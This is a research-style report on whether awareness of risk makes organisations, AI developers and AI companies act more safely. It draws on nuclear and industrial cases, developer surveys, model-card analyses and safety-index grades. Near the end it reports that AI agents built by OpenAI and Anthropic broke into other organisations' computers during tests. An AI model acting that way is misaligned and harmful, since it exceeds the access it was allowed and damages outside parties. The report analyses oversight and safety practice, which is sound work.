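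Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. He also found that organisations learned little from near misses when an honest account would have harmed their interests. But there has been no accidental nuclear war, and a supporter of high-reliability theory can argue that each near miss shows the safeguards worked. Sagan replies that some crises ended well because of luck or one person's good sense, which no organisation can rely on. We can't settle this from the archives, because they don't show how many near misses a safe system would have had. Sagan's evidence about how accidents happen is stronger, since the crash at Thule alone shows that a backup can add a risk.

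### Preparing without naming the event

An organisation can prepare for a surprise by planning around what it might lose instead of what might cause the loss. A tsunami, a storm, a fire or a saboteur can each cut the power to a nuclear plant, and planners cannot list every possible cause. The list of what a reactor needs is much shorter, and includes electricity and cooling water. Dulac and colleagues give the example of lifeboats, which help passengers whatever sinks the ship.

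A safety margin works in a similar way, as the extra height of the Onagawa nuclear plant did in 2011. But margins cost money, and adding them carelessly can cause harm. After the Titanic sank, the owners of the Eastland, an American passenger ship, added lifeboats that made the already unstable ship more top-heavy. It rolled over at a Chicago dock in 1915, killing 844 people.

Drills help people carry out a written plan under stress. *Contingency Planning*, an article on the lessons of the 2010 oil spill, notes that the Deepwater Horizon had regular fire drills, which probably saved some lives. Of the 126 people on board, 115 survived. The article found no sign that BP or the government had ever held a full-scale test of their plans for the worst possible spill. The contrast suggests that drills help, but evacuating a rig is also much easier than stopping a leak a mile underwater.

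Backups need testing too. Operators of the Oroville Dam in California had not used its emergency spillway in nearly fifty years. When the main spillway cracked during the heavy rains of February 2017, they kept using it but reduced the flow, and the reservoir rose until water ran over the emergency spillway. Within minutes geologists saw this water eroding the hillside below, which threatened to collapse and release the reservoir. As Eisenberg and colleagues describe, operators then sent far more water down the broken main spillway, which lowered the reservoir in time. They could do this because the damaged spillway still worked and they were free to use it.

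Many companies give every worker the authority to stop work that seems unsafe, which should help against dangers that managers haven't thought of. This can work, as it did on the Carl Vinson, but it didn't prevent the Deepwater Horizon explosion. Workers on the rig had this authority, but when a pressure test gave a worrying result on the day of the explosion, they talked themselves into a harmless explanation and carried on. The authority to stop work is of little use if nobody recognises the danger, or if people expect trouble for causing a delay.

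American nuclear plants have made one of the most thorough attempts to prepare for an emergency without specifying its cause in advance. After Fukushima, they bought portable pumps, generators, hoses and cables that workers can connect if the permanent systems fail. Two shared depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, can send more within about 24 hours. The rules require each plant to cope with a long loss of power and normal cooling water, whatever the cause.

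Fukushima offers some evidence for this approach. TEPCO had placed fire engines at the plant after an earthquake in 2007 caused a fire at another of its sites. In 2011 workers used them to pump water into the reactors, though TEPCO had not bought them for that purpose. But the workers had to improvise the connections under terrible conditions, they started too late to save the first reactor, and much of the water leaked away before it reached the fuel. American plants have since installed connection points and practised using them, which should remove some of these problems.

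No American plant has yet needed the equipment to prevent a meltdown, so the case for it depends mainly on inspections, timed exercises and risk models. These can show that a crew can connect a pump in time, but not that it could do so after an earthquake had blocked the roads and injured some of the staff. It is also unclear how much awareness of the risk contributed to the purchases. American companies began buying the equipment shortly before their regulator made it compulsory in March 2012, but they already had good reason to expect an order.

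## Do AI practitioners who know the risks work more safely?

A software engineer who adds an AI model to a product makes many safety decisions herself, unlike TEPCO's engineers, who had no authority to build a seawall. She may choose the model, test it and write the warnings for its users. In ordinary workplaces, people who know more about safety behave more safely, at least in matters they control. Awareness of risk should therefore be relatively likely to make AI practitioners work more safely.

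Researchers have found that awareness of AI's risks is widespread among practitioners, but that precautions are patchy. They have mostly studied ordinary harms, such as biased answers and leaked personal data, so the evidence applies to catastrophic risks only by analogy. They have rarely, if ever, followed practitioners over time to see whether the more aware ones worked more safely.

### Developers who build on other people's models

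Many companies that put AI into their products adapt a model somebody else has trained rather than train one from scratch. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied the developers who do this. They interviewed 18 developers and analysed 16 of the interviews, because two participants gave no useful answers. They also surveyed 86 practitioners and examined 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that caused harm or nearly did.

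Gao and colleagues asked the survey respondents about eight concerns, and at least 78% rated each one very or extremely important. The figure was 97% for harmful or private material in the data used to adapt a model. But *Raising AI Ethics Awareness*, which describes a quiz-based workshop for software practitioners, cites research that found a significant gap in their knowledge of AI ethics. Both findings could be right, since it is easier to agree that a listed failure matters than to think of it unprompted.

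Practice fell short mainly at the start of a project, when developers prepare and choose a model. Only five of the 16 interviewees described looking into a model's known weaknesses, and three described working out what would be sensitive for the software's users. Half relied on the reputation of the company that supplied the model or data. One said that many people choose Meta's models and that "you don't really need to think too much about the ethical side".

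Far more developers (14 of the 16) tested for failures later on, but their tests varied greatly. One developer combined automatic scoring with human review, while another asked the model a few random questions. Developers again did less after release, and 13% of survey respondents never collected user feedback about failures.

The survey respondents agreed that many things made failures hard to prevent:

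| Obstacle | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| The model's workings are hard to understand | 87% |
| Gaps in technical knowledge | 86% |
| Lack of good tests and benchmarks | 85% |
| Too few staff | 83% |
| Risk policies that are hard to interpret | 79% |
| Too little money or time | 74% |
| Safeguards that make the product perform worse | 64% |

Gao and colleagues emphasize the lack of concrete guidance most. One interviewee's company banned any "untrusted third-party library" without defining "untrusted", so staff had to decide for themselves. Most of these obstacles concern how to respond to a danger rather than how serious it is, so more warnings would not remove them.

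The evidence about the early stages is weaker than the study's size suggests. The survey covered only the more commonly mentioned practices, so the finding that developers neglect early checks depends on the 16 interviews. A developer may have read a model's documentation without mentioning it in an hour-long interview. On the other hand, the researchers contacted 667 people through Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and only 13 of them gave interviews. Those volunteers may well care more about safety than most developers do.

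Nearly everyone in the study was aware of the risks, so it could not compare aware developers with unaware ones. It shows that awareness is not enough for good practice, but a less aware group might have done even worse.

The study also provides almost no evidence about catastrophic risk. When participants brought up superintelligence, the interviewers steered them back to technical failures, and only two of the 16 worked on systems whose failure could kill someone or do serious damage.

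### What developers write about their models' risks

A model card is a page where a developer describes a model, including what it is for and what can go wrong. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, collected all 461,181 cards on Hugging Face in July 2024. About 14% had a section on risks, but most of those sections contained only the website's blank template. Only 9,668 cards, or 2%, listed an actual risk. Many developers had copied their text from another card.

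The other 98% may still have known about the risks. Many models on the site are slightly altered versions of other models, whose cards may already list the main problems, and the site sets no standard for what a card must contain. Even a card that acknowledges risks doesn't show whether the developer worked safely.

The cards are more informative about which risks developers think of. Rao and colleagues compared them with risks researchers had described in academic and industry publications, and with news reports of incidents. They used a language model to extract and sort the risks, and its sorting matched their own on 84% of a sample of 50. The table shows each category's share of the risks or incidents in each source.

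| Type of risk | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as fraud | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Most of the risks that developers mentioned were either bias and toxic content (44%) or technical limitations (37%). Together, these problems made up about half of the incidents. They are also what a developer sees when testing a model. Someone who trains an image generator will notice if it draws women only as nurses, but may never learn that a scammer is using its pictures on a dating site. One card listed "outputs realistic faces" as a risk without explaining who might be harmed or how.

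Gao and colleagues found a similar gap. On average, their survey respondents rated irresponsible use of the software the least important of the eight concerns, yet it featured in 31% of the incidents. Awareness therefore seems strongest for failures that developers can observe themselves. Developers would probably find a catastrophe harder to notice in this way, because none of them has seen an AI system cause one.

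The risk that an AI system might pursue its own goals, the category closest to loss of control, made up less than 1% of developers' mentions and less than 1% of the incidents. We can't judge from this comparison whether developers pay the risk too little attention, because past incidents are a poor guide to a disaster that has never happened.

### Are experts who know safety research more concerned?

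Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked directly about catastrophic risk. He surveyed 111 people with training or work experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics, and asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek certain things, such as their own survival. Only 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.)

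People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in opinion. The knowledge-deficit model predicts a link in this direction, but Kahan and colleagues did not find one in their survey of the American public.

But much of the link may come from who was in the sample. About ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that Field himself attended. Their average agreement with the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with about 3.3 for everyone else. If they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence, these ten people alone would produce a correlation of about −0.18, even if familiarity made no difference among the other hundred.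 They may also have been concerned before they became familiar with the idea, since people who worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers or apply for such a fellowship.

Field also ran a small experiment, which is a better test of whether information raises concern. Each respondent read one of four passages chosen at random. Three warned about AI or other powerful technologies, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention catastrophe. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this part of the survey, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

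The survey gives the knowledge-deficit model only weak support. About 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and those already interested in AI safety were probably more likely to reply. He also asked respondents what they thought but did not measure how they worked.

The industry responses suggest that people can support safety work without being very concerned about catastrophe. The industry respondents, fewer than twenty people, were the most likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated (average 3.6) but the least likely to agree that safety work often slows progress and wastes time (1.9). An engineer who thinks talk of extinction is silly may still test a model carefully because she doesn't want it to embarrass her employer.

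### Experiments with codes of ethics

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether reminding software developers of their responsibilities changes their decisions. In the study, 63 students and 105 professionals responded to 11 short dilemmas, such as whether to copy confidential data to a personal hard drive to finish the work at home or stay late at the office. About half of the participants first saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing. Their answers did not differ significantly from the others' on any dilemma.

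The researchers told the other half that strong ethical standards were the backbone of their imaginary company. Both groups were therefore reminded of ethics, which made any effect of the code harder to detect. Some dilemmas were also too easy to show a difference. In one, 59 of the 63 students chose to stay late. The result suggests that a written code adds little to a general appeal to ethics, at least in hypothetical decisions. Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results, and several found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code.

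A later trial also found no effect. In *Codes of ethics in IT* (2025), researchers showed a multimedia version of the ACM code to a randomly chosen subset of 225 IT students and professionals. Those who saw it answered questions about ethical dilemmas much as the others did.

A news story may have had more influence. Volkswagen had programmed some diesel cars to pollute less when they detected an emissions test, and one of the 2018 dilemmas involved similar cheating software. None of the 19 students who recalled the scandal was willing to build the software, but some of the other students were. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may respond to examples of what happened to others. But the students who followed the news may have been more conscientious to begin with.

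Specific instructions have clearer effects. In 2017 and 2018, Alena Naiakshina and colleagues asked computer science students to write code that stored users' passwords. None of the students stored them securely unless the researchers had told them to. Some said they would have done so for a real company, so in 2019 the researchers hired freelancers who believed the job was real. Freelancers who were asked for secure storage were more than three times as likely to provide it as those who were not. The students and freelancers had good reason to know that passwords are sensitive, but many treated security as part of the job only when they were asked for it.

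### What an aware employee can change

Such instructions usually come from managers, and an employee who sees a risk her managers have ignored has less influence. An engineer at Larkfield, the invented chatbot company, could add questions about dangerous viruses to the team's tests in an afternoon, but she could not postpone the launch. According to McNamara and colleagues, Volkswagen's engineers complained to their managers about the cheating software but did not go to the authorities. By 2018 the scandal had cost the company about $30 billion.

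Staff who work on these problems full-time face similar limits. In 2023 Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people who were trying to put AI ethics into practice at technology companies. According to Gao and colleagues' summary, the companies gave ethical problems low priority, kept reorganising the teams and let daily work depart from their stated principles. Ali and colleagues also found that people who raised concerns often took a personal risk. Their interviewees dealt mostly with ordinary harms, but a frontier company that keeps reorganising its biosecurity team would probably have the same problems.

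Surveys of staff at frontier AI companies are rare. In 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues surveyed 51 experts from leading AI companies, universities and civil society. Almost all (98%) agreed that the companies should test models for dangerous capabilities before release and let outsiders audit them. The company staff tended to agree with the proposed safety practices more strongly than the other experts. Agreeing in a survey is easy, though, and the results don't show whether anybody pressed an employer to adopt these practices.

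Employees have more power when they act together, because AI companies compete fiercely for skilled staff. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

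Staff don't always use this power to demand more caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Many of these employees held a stake in the company and would have lost money if it collapsed. An employee can worry about catastrophic risk and still have strong reasons to keep the company in business.

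An employee who can't persuade her colleagues may warn people outside the company. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to do so without retaliation. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. The Future of Life Institute grades companies on their whistleblowing policies. California's law on frontier AI now protects employees who report a catastrophic danger, but only if their job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. An engineer elsewhere in the company who notices a danger may have to rely on the older whistleblower laws.

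## Do AI companies that acknowledge catastrophic risk have stronger safety practices?

AI companies whose leaders talk publicly about catastrophic risk probably have stronger safeguards. Among nine leading AI companies that outside experts graded in 2026, those that acknowledged extreme risks most fully tended to get the best grades. But a chief executive's warnings alone were a less reliable guide to safety practices, and even the best companies got only a D+ for their preparations to control much more capable AI.

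### Which risks the largest companies name

The broadest evidence on acknowledgement comes from Saeri and colleagues, who sampled the world's 100 largest listed companies and another 100 chosen at random from the next 900. Early in 2026 they collected annual reports and searched company websites, which produced almost 14,000 results. Language models sorted the results and marked passages about AI risk, and a human reviewer made the final decision on each document and each acknowledgement. The researchers also emailed the companies to ask for corrections, and 16 of the 173 companies they reached replied.

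To find out whether companies name the most serious risks, the researchers measured seriousness using a companion survey in which 272 specialists in AI risk rated the same 24 risks over three rounds. For 18 of the risks, the specialists put the chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 above 10% if companies and governments took no further measures. Specialists in AI risk may be more worried than other researchers, so their ranking is probably more useful than their percentages.

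| Risk | Among the experts' five most severe? | Share of the 100 largest companies acknowledging it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | No | 41% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Yes | 35% |
| Fraud and scams | No | 29% |
| Loss of privacy | No | 26% |
| False information | Yes | 16% |
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or self-copying | Yes | 4% |
| Competitive dynamics, or racing at the expense of safety | Yes | 0% |
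| Concentration of power in the owners of advanced AI | Yes | 0% |

Across 23 risks, the correlation between severity and acknowledgement was −0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.54 to 0.28. The researchers left out one other risk because its data were poor. The interval is wide because the sample is small, and companies may be slightly more likely to acknowledge more severe risks or moderately less likely to. The data do not support the idea that they concentrate on the most severe ones.

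The apparent exception, 35% for weapons and cyberattacks, probably reflects concern about ordinary cybersecurity more than biological weapons. The category is so broad that a bank warning of criminals using AI to write malware counts the same as a developer warning of an engineered virus.

Thirteen of the 100 largest companies develop general-purpose AI, including Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. They acknowledged 8.1 risks on average, compared with 2.9 for all 100 companies. Eleven (85%) acknowledged discrimination, but only two (15%) acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the goals of its designers or users. The misalignment figure may be too low, because Saeri and colleagues left out documents about individual models, where developers often report tests for misalignment. They also counted a subsidiary's documents only when these clearly represented the parent company.

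Self-interest may explain much of the pattern. A company whose AI discriminates can be sued, so its investors will want to know about the risk. The harm from a reckless race between developers would fall mostly on other people, and a warning that AI could give its owners too much power might apply to the company's own plans. Companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk if the experts thought their sector was vulnerable to it, by 7.4 percentage points for each extra point on a five-point vulnerability scale. But companies that the experts thought most responsible for dealing with a risk were no more likely to mention it.

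The −0.16 figure comes from comparing risks, not companies, so it cannot show whether companies that acknowledge more risks are safer. The researchers also did not measure safety practices. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measure against AI risks but only 68 acknowledged any of the 24 risks, so at least three reported measures without acknowledging a risk. The sample excludes OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek because their shares were not publicly traded.

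### How the Future of Life Institute grades AI companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers those three companies and six others. The Institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets independent experts test a model before release. Most of the evidence was public, but five companies also answered a questionnaire: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, the Chinese developer that signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu AI.

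Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in up to six domains, according to their expertise. They judged companies against an absolute standard and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute converted the letters to numbers, with 4.3 for an A+ and 0 for an F. It averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score.

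| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | C- | D- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | D | F | F |
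| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F |

These grades come from the index's table, but some grades in its text differ. For example, the text lists OpenAI's overall grade as C+ and the highest grade for existential safety as C-.

The domains cover different steps between awareness of a risk and an effective safeguard. Risk assessment covers tests that companies have carried out, and safety frameworks cover what they promise to do. The experts graded current harms using safety benchmarks, privacy, military use and each company's record of incidents. Existential safety covers plans and research for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The table omits the other two domains, governance and information sharing.

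### Do companies that acknowledge more get better grades?

The Future of Life Institute also collected what each company and its leaders have said about extreme risks, which allows a rough comparison. In the next table, a company gets 2 for acknowledgement if both it and its leaders discuss extreme risks, 1 if only one of them does, and 0 if neither does. The last column scores only the chief executive, with 2 for repeated warnings, 1 for a more limited sign of concern, and 0 for neither. The codes and all the correlations calculated from them are this report's own and do not appear in the index.

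| Company | Evidence from the index | Company and leaders | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei puts the chance of catastrophe at about 25%, and the company regularly warns of extreme risks | 2 | 2 |
| OpenAI | The company calls the risks of superintelligence potentially catastrophic, and Sam Altman has warned of extinction, though he now sounds more optimistic | 2 | 2 |
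| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis often warns of extreme risks, but the leaders of its parent company, Google, do not | 1 | 2 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg has played down existential risk, but the company's latest framework says more about catastrophe | 1 | 0 |
| Z.ai | The chief executive signed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now, but company statements do not discuss extreme risks | 1 | 1 |
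| Alibaba Cloud | Neither the company nor its leaders say much about extreme risks | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | Elon Musk has warned for years that AI could kill everyone, but the company itself is silent | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | The company does not discuss extreme risks, and its founder rarely speaks in public | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | Arthur Mensch calls many warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics" | 0 | 0 |

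A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings match, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The first step is to rank the nine companies from 1 (lowest) to 9 (highest) on each measure, giving tied companies the average of the places they share. For acknowledgement by companies and leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI share the top two places, so each gets 8.5. The four companies with a code of 1 get 5.5 each, and the three with a code of 0 get 2 each.

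Subtracting the average rank, 5, from every rank gives each company one number for acknowledgement and one for its overall score. Multiplying each company's two numbers and adding up the nine products gives 49. The squares add up to 52.5 for acknowledgement and 60 for the overall scores. The correlation is 49 ÷ √(52.5 × 60), or 0.87.

| Grade | Correlation with acknowledgement by company and leaders | Correlation with the chief executive's warnings |
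|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Safety frameworks | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Risk assessment | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Current harms | 0.64 | 0.53 |

Companies that acknowledge more risk tend to get better grades on every measure in the table. The link is strongest for safety frameworks, which are documents, and weakest for current harms, the measure closest to actual results. Companies that talk about risk may be better at writing policies than at preventing harm. But most current harms are far from catastrophic, so a company could worry a great deal about biological weapons while neglecting its users' privacy.

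### Why xAI matters

xAI is the main reason that chief executives' warnings predict grades less well. Musk called AI humanity's biggest existential threat in 2014, and ten years later he put the chance that it "goes bad" at 10–20%. Yet his company came seventh of nine. The experts who graded it saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and they found nothing in its framework that tied a dangerous test result to a decision about release. Without xAI, the correlation between chief executives' warnings and overall scores would rise from 0.64 to 0.85.

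*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes two episodes that fit this pattern. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results. It had also set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities in a draft framework. Grok 4's cyber capabilities exceeded those thresholds, and the final framework, published the following month, omitted them.

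Meta is the opposite case, since Zuckerberg has been one of the more sceptical chief executives about catastrophic risk but the company came fourth, well ahead of xAI. This may be because a chief executive can give a warning in an interview without consulting anyone, whereas an official company statement usually needs the agreement of lawyers, managers and technical staff. If so, a company statement is better evidence than an interview that people other than the chief executive take the risk seriously.

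A leader may have other reasons to warn of danger. In 2026 Musk told jurors that AI "could kill us all" during his lawsuit against Altman, who runs a rival company. Musk had been saying similar things for more than a decade, so the lawsuit can't explain his concern, but it gave him a reason to voice it that was unrelated to safety at xAI.

### How far to trust the correlation

Chance would rarely produce correlations this strong, even with only nine companies, so it is not the biggest problem. There are 1,260 ways to assign two 2s, four 1s and three 0s to nine companies, and only three of them produce a correlation of 0.87 or more with the overall scores. For the chief executives' codes, 26 of the 630 possible arrangements, or about one in 24, produce a correlation of 0.64 or more.

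The coding is a bigger problem, because it is subjective and the coder can see the grades. Meta's code of 1 depends partly on its safety framework, which also affects its grades, and on remarks by its chief AI officer from before he joined the company. If Meta were coded 0, the correlation for companies and leaders would fall from 0.87 to 0.75. The chief executives' codes also depend on who counts as the chief executive. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, has said that the biggest risk of AI could be missing out. If his views replaced those of Hassabis, the correlation with overall scores would fall from 0.64 to 0.47.

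The grades are not independent of the statements either. The experts who graded the companies saw the evidence on public warnings, and they may have graded companies that sound responsible more leniently in other areas. Acknowledgement also counts directly toward the overall score, as one of ten indicators under information sharing. The correlation is 0.81 when the overall score is replaced with the average of the letter grades for the other five domains, so this overlap explains only a little of the link.

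The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, has a stake in the subject because it campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Two of the index's 37 indicators are whether a company answered the Institute's questionnaire and whether it endorsed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which the Institute organised. The Institute also chose the evidence and the panel, but outside experts gave the grades. If the index simply rewarded companies for sharing the Institute's fears, xAI would have scored higher.

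Even if the ranking is accurate, some companies may be more careful for reasons other than their acknowledgement of catastrophic risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have some of the most capable models and more money than most of the other companies, which could explain both their warnings and their grades.

Country could also matter, because all three companies coded 0 are Chinese or French. The Institute's staff gave the experts a summary of Chinese law to make the comparison fairer. Among the five American-owned companies, the correlation is still 0.87 for companies and leaders, but falls to 0.35 for chief executives. Five companies are too few to be conclusive, but the results suggest that country is not the whole explanation.

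### The best grades are still low

A rank correlation would be just as high if every company's score were halved, because it compares only their order. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3. On existential safety, the category closest to catastrophic risk, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D and the other six failed. An engineer looking for a more careful employer can use the ranking to choose between these companies, but it doesn't show whether any of them is careful enough.

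According to the Future of Life Institute, even the three highest-scoring companies had no explicit strategy for keeping highly capable AI under control. They scored above the rest because they had published more safety research and given more support to outside researchers. One expert called Anthropic's plan sensible but "entirely inadequate". Most of the people making these judgements think the danger is serious. Someone who doubts that AI could escape human control would mark the companies less harshly.

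Some of the gaps concern specific practices and depend less on such judgements. None of the nine had run a human uplift trial on the model that the index assessed. These trials give one group access to a model and another only ordinary tools, then compare how well they do at a task related to causing harm. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished their work only after many of its staff had been using the model for some time. Their findings would have come too late if the model had been dangerous inside the company.

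The Institute concluded that leaders' public messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were an unreliable guide to what their companies did. This can be consistent with the correlation of 0.87. Google DeepMind, for example, does more on safety than six of the companies, but less than one would expect from Hassabis's warnings. The experts also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause, so the companies with the highest grades have not always kept their standards.

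### What companies promise in their safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* examines the promises themselves more closely. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues, and supported each score with quotations. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company's decisions. A firm promise ("we will") scored higher than a vague one ("we may consider").

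| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Treating risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 38% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 27% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 28% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 23% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 5% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 14% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 8% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 8% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% |

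The median score was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best provision on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could promise much more without inventing provisions.

These results broadly agree with the Future of Life Institute's grades, and both rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest. The agreement confirms less than it appears to, because the Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks and some of its evidence from SaferAI. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The Anthropic policy that SaferAI scored was the May 2025 version, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

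Companies that were better at identifying risks tended to be better at treating them, but the rank correlation between the two columns, again calculated for this report, is only 0.43. xAI is once more the clearest exception. The SaferAI researchers thought its five-step account of how someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon was the best in the industry, but xAI scored lowest for treating risks. On security against theft, it said only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", and scored 0%.

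Microsoft and Amazon are exceptions in the other direction. Both scored poorly on identifying risks, but Microsoft came third on treating them, and Amazon scored highest on security measures (74%), with nearly three pages on topics such as encryption. Both sell cloud computing to customers who demand good security, so they had a commercial reason to develop these skills whatever they thought about catastrophic risk from AI.

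None of the twelve companies scored above 10% for having a process to discover kinds of danger that nobody has identified yet. Amazon and G42 suggested that their testers might come across new risks, and Nvidia mentioned testing for "emerging risks", but no company explained how it would look for them. Nine of the twelve also scored 10% or less for monitoring released models for new dangers. The frameworks mostly cover a short list of named threats, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

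Drills could help with dangers that aren't on the list. SaferAI scored a version of Anthropic's policy that committed the company to drills for incidents such as model theft or the discovery of a serious flaw in a released model. But the policy doesn't show whether Anthropic held the drills or promptly fixed the problems they exposed, which Britain did not do after Exercise Cygnus.

SaferAI scored only the text of the companies' frameworks, so a low score doesn't prove that a company is careless. Outsiders would also struggle to check the results, because no company set a measurable target for its safeguards, such as stopping 99% of attempts to get past a filter.

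### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

An earlier set of promises better shows what companies do after they sign. In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gives a company a point for each one it had publicly shown it met by the end of 2024.

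Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. The average may be too high, because companies earned some points without doing anything new. Several got full marks for watermarking although they make no models that produce images or sound. All sixteen companies also got a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum, because all had joined the same US government consortium. However, companies had mostly not promised to publish what they did, so some may have kept commitments without disclosing it.

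The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier AI, took the top six places. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Membership helped them earn one of the 30 points, given for a forum that shares information about risks, but this explains at most 3.3 percentage points of the gap of almost 34.

Joining the Forum is a way of acknowledging catastrophic risk, so this result fits the pattern in the Future of Life Institute's grades. It doesn't show that joining made the companies more careful, because the members (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta) are among the richest and most prominent AI developers, and they publish far more about their models than a company like Palantir, which mostly builds software around models. The seven companies that signed the commitments first also scored higher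 (69.0%) than the eight that signed two months later (44.6%). Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories already worked in ways that suited the commitments, in which case their higher scores are weak evidence that the commitments changed anything.

The companies did worst on the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. (Wang and colleagues give the average as 22.9% in one place, but 17% fits the scores they report for individual companies.) OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators. Only Anthropic said it had a programme to detect threats from its own staff.

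Some of the zeros are less alarming than they look. Several of the companies mostly use other people's models and have few weights to protect, and Meta was giving away the weights of its main models at the time. A company may also keep its security arrangements secret so that thieves can't study them. But each of the three indicators was publicly met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

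## Did AI companies change course when their own systems proved dangerous?

Following each company over time avoids confusing the effect of awareness with lasting differences between companies. From 2023 to early 2026, leading AI companies weakened their promises to stop work on a model that became too dangerous, even though several of their leaders kept warning of catastrophe. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that AI agents they had built to carry out long tasks with little supervision had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Both companies paused some of their work for only weeks, but OpenAI has kept the closer monitoring it introduced at the same time.

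### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels and required higher levels for more capable models. If the models improved faster than the safeguards, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer). According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the promise covered releasing models as well as developing them.

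The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the later revisions. These are the changes most relevant to the pause promise and to outside checks on the company:

| Date | Version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but allowed six months between full tests instead of three |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the level below it |
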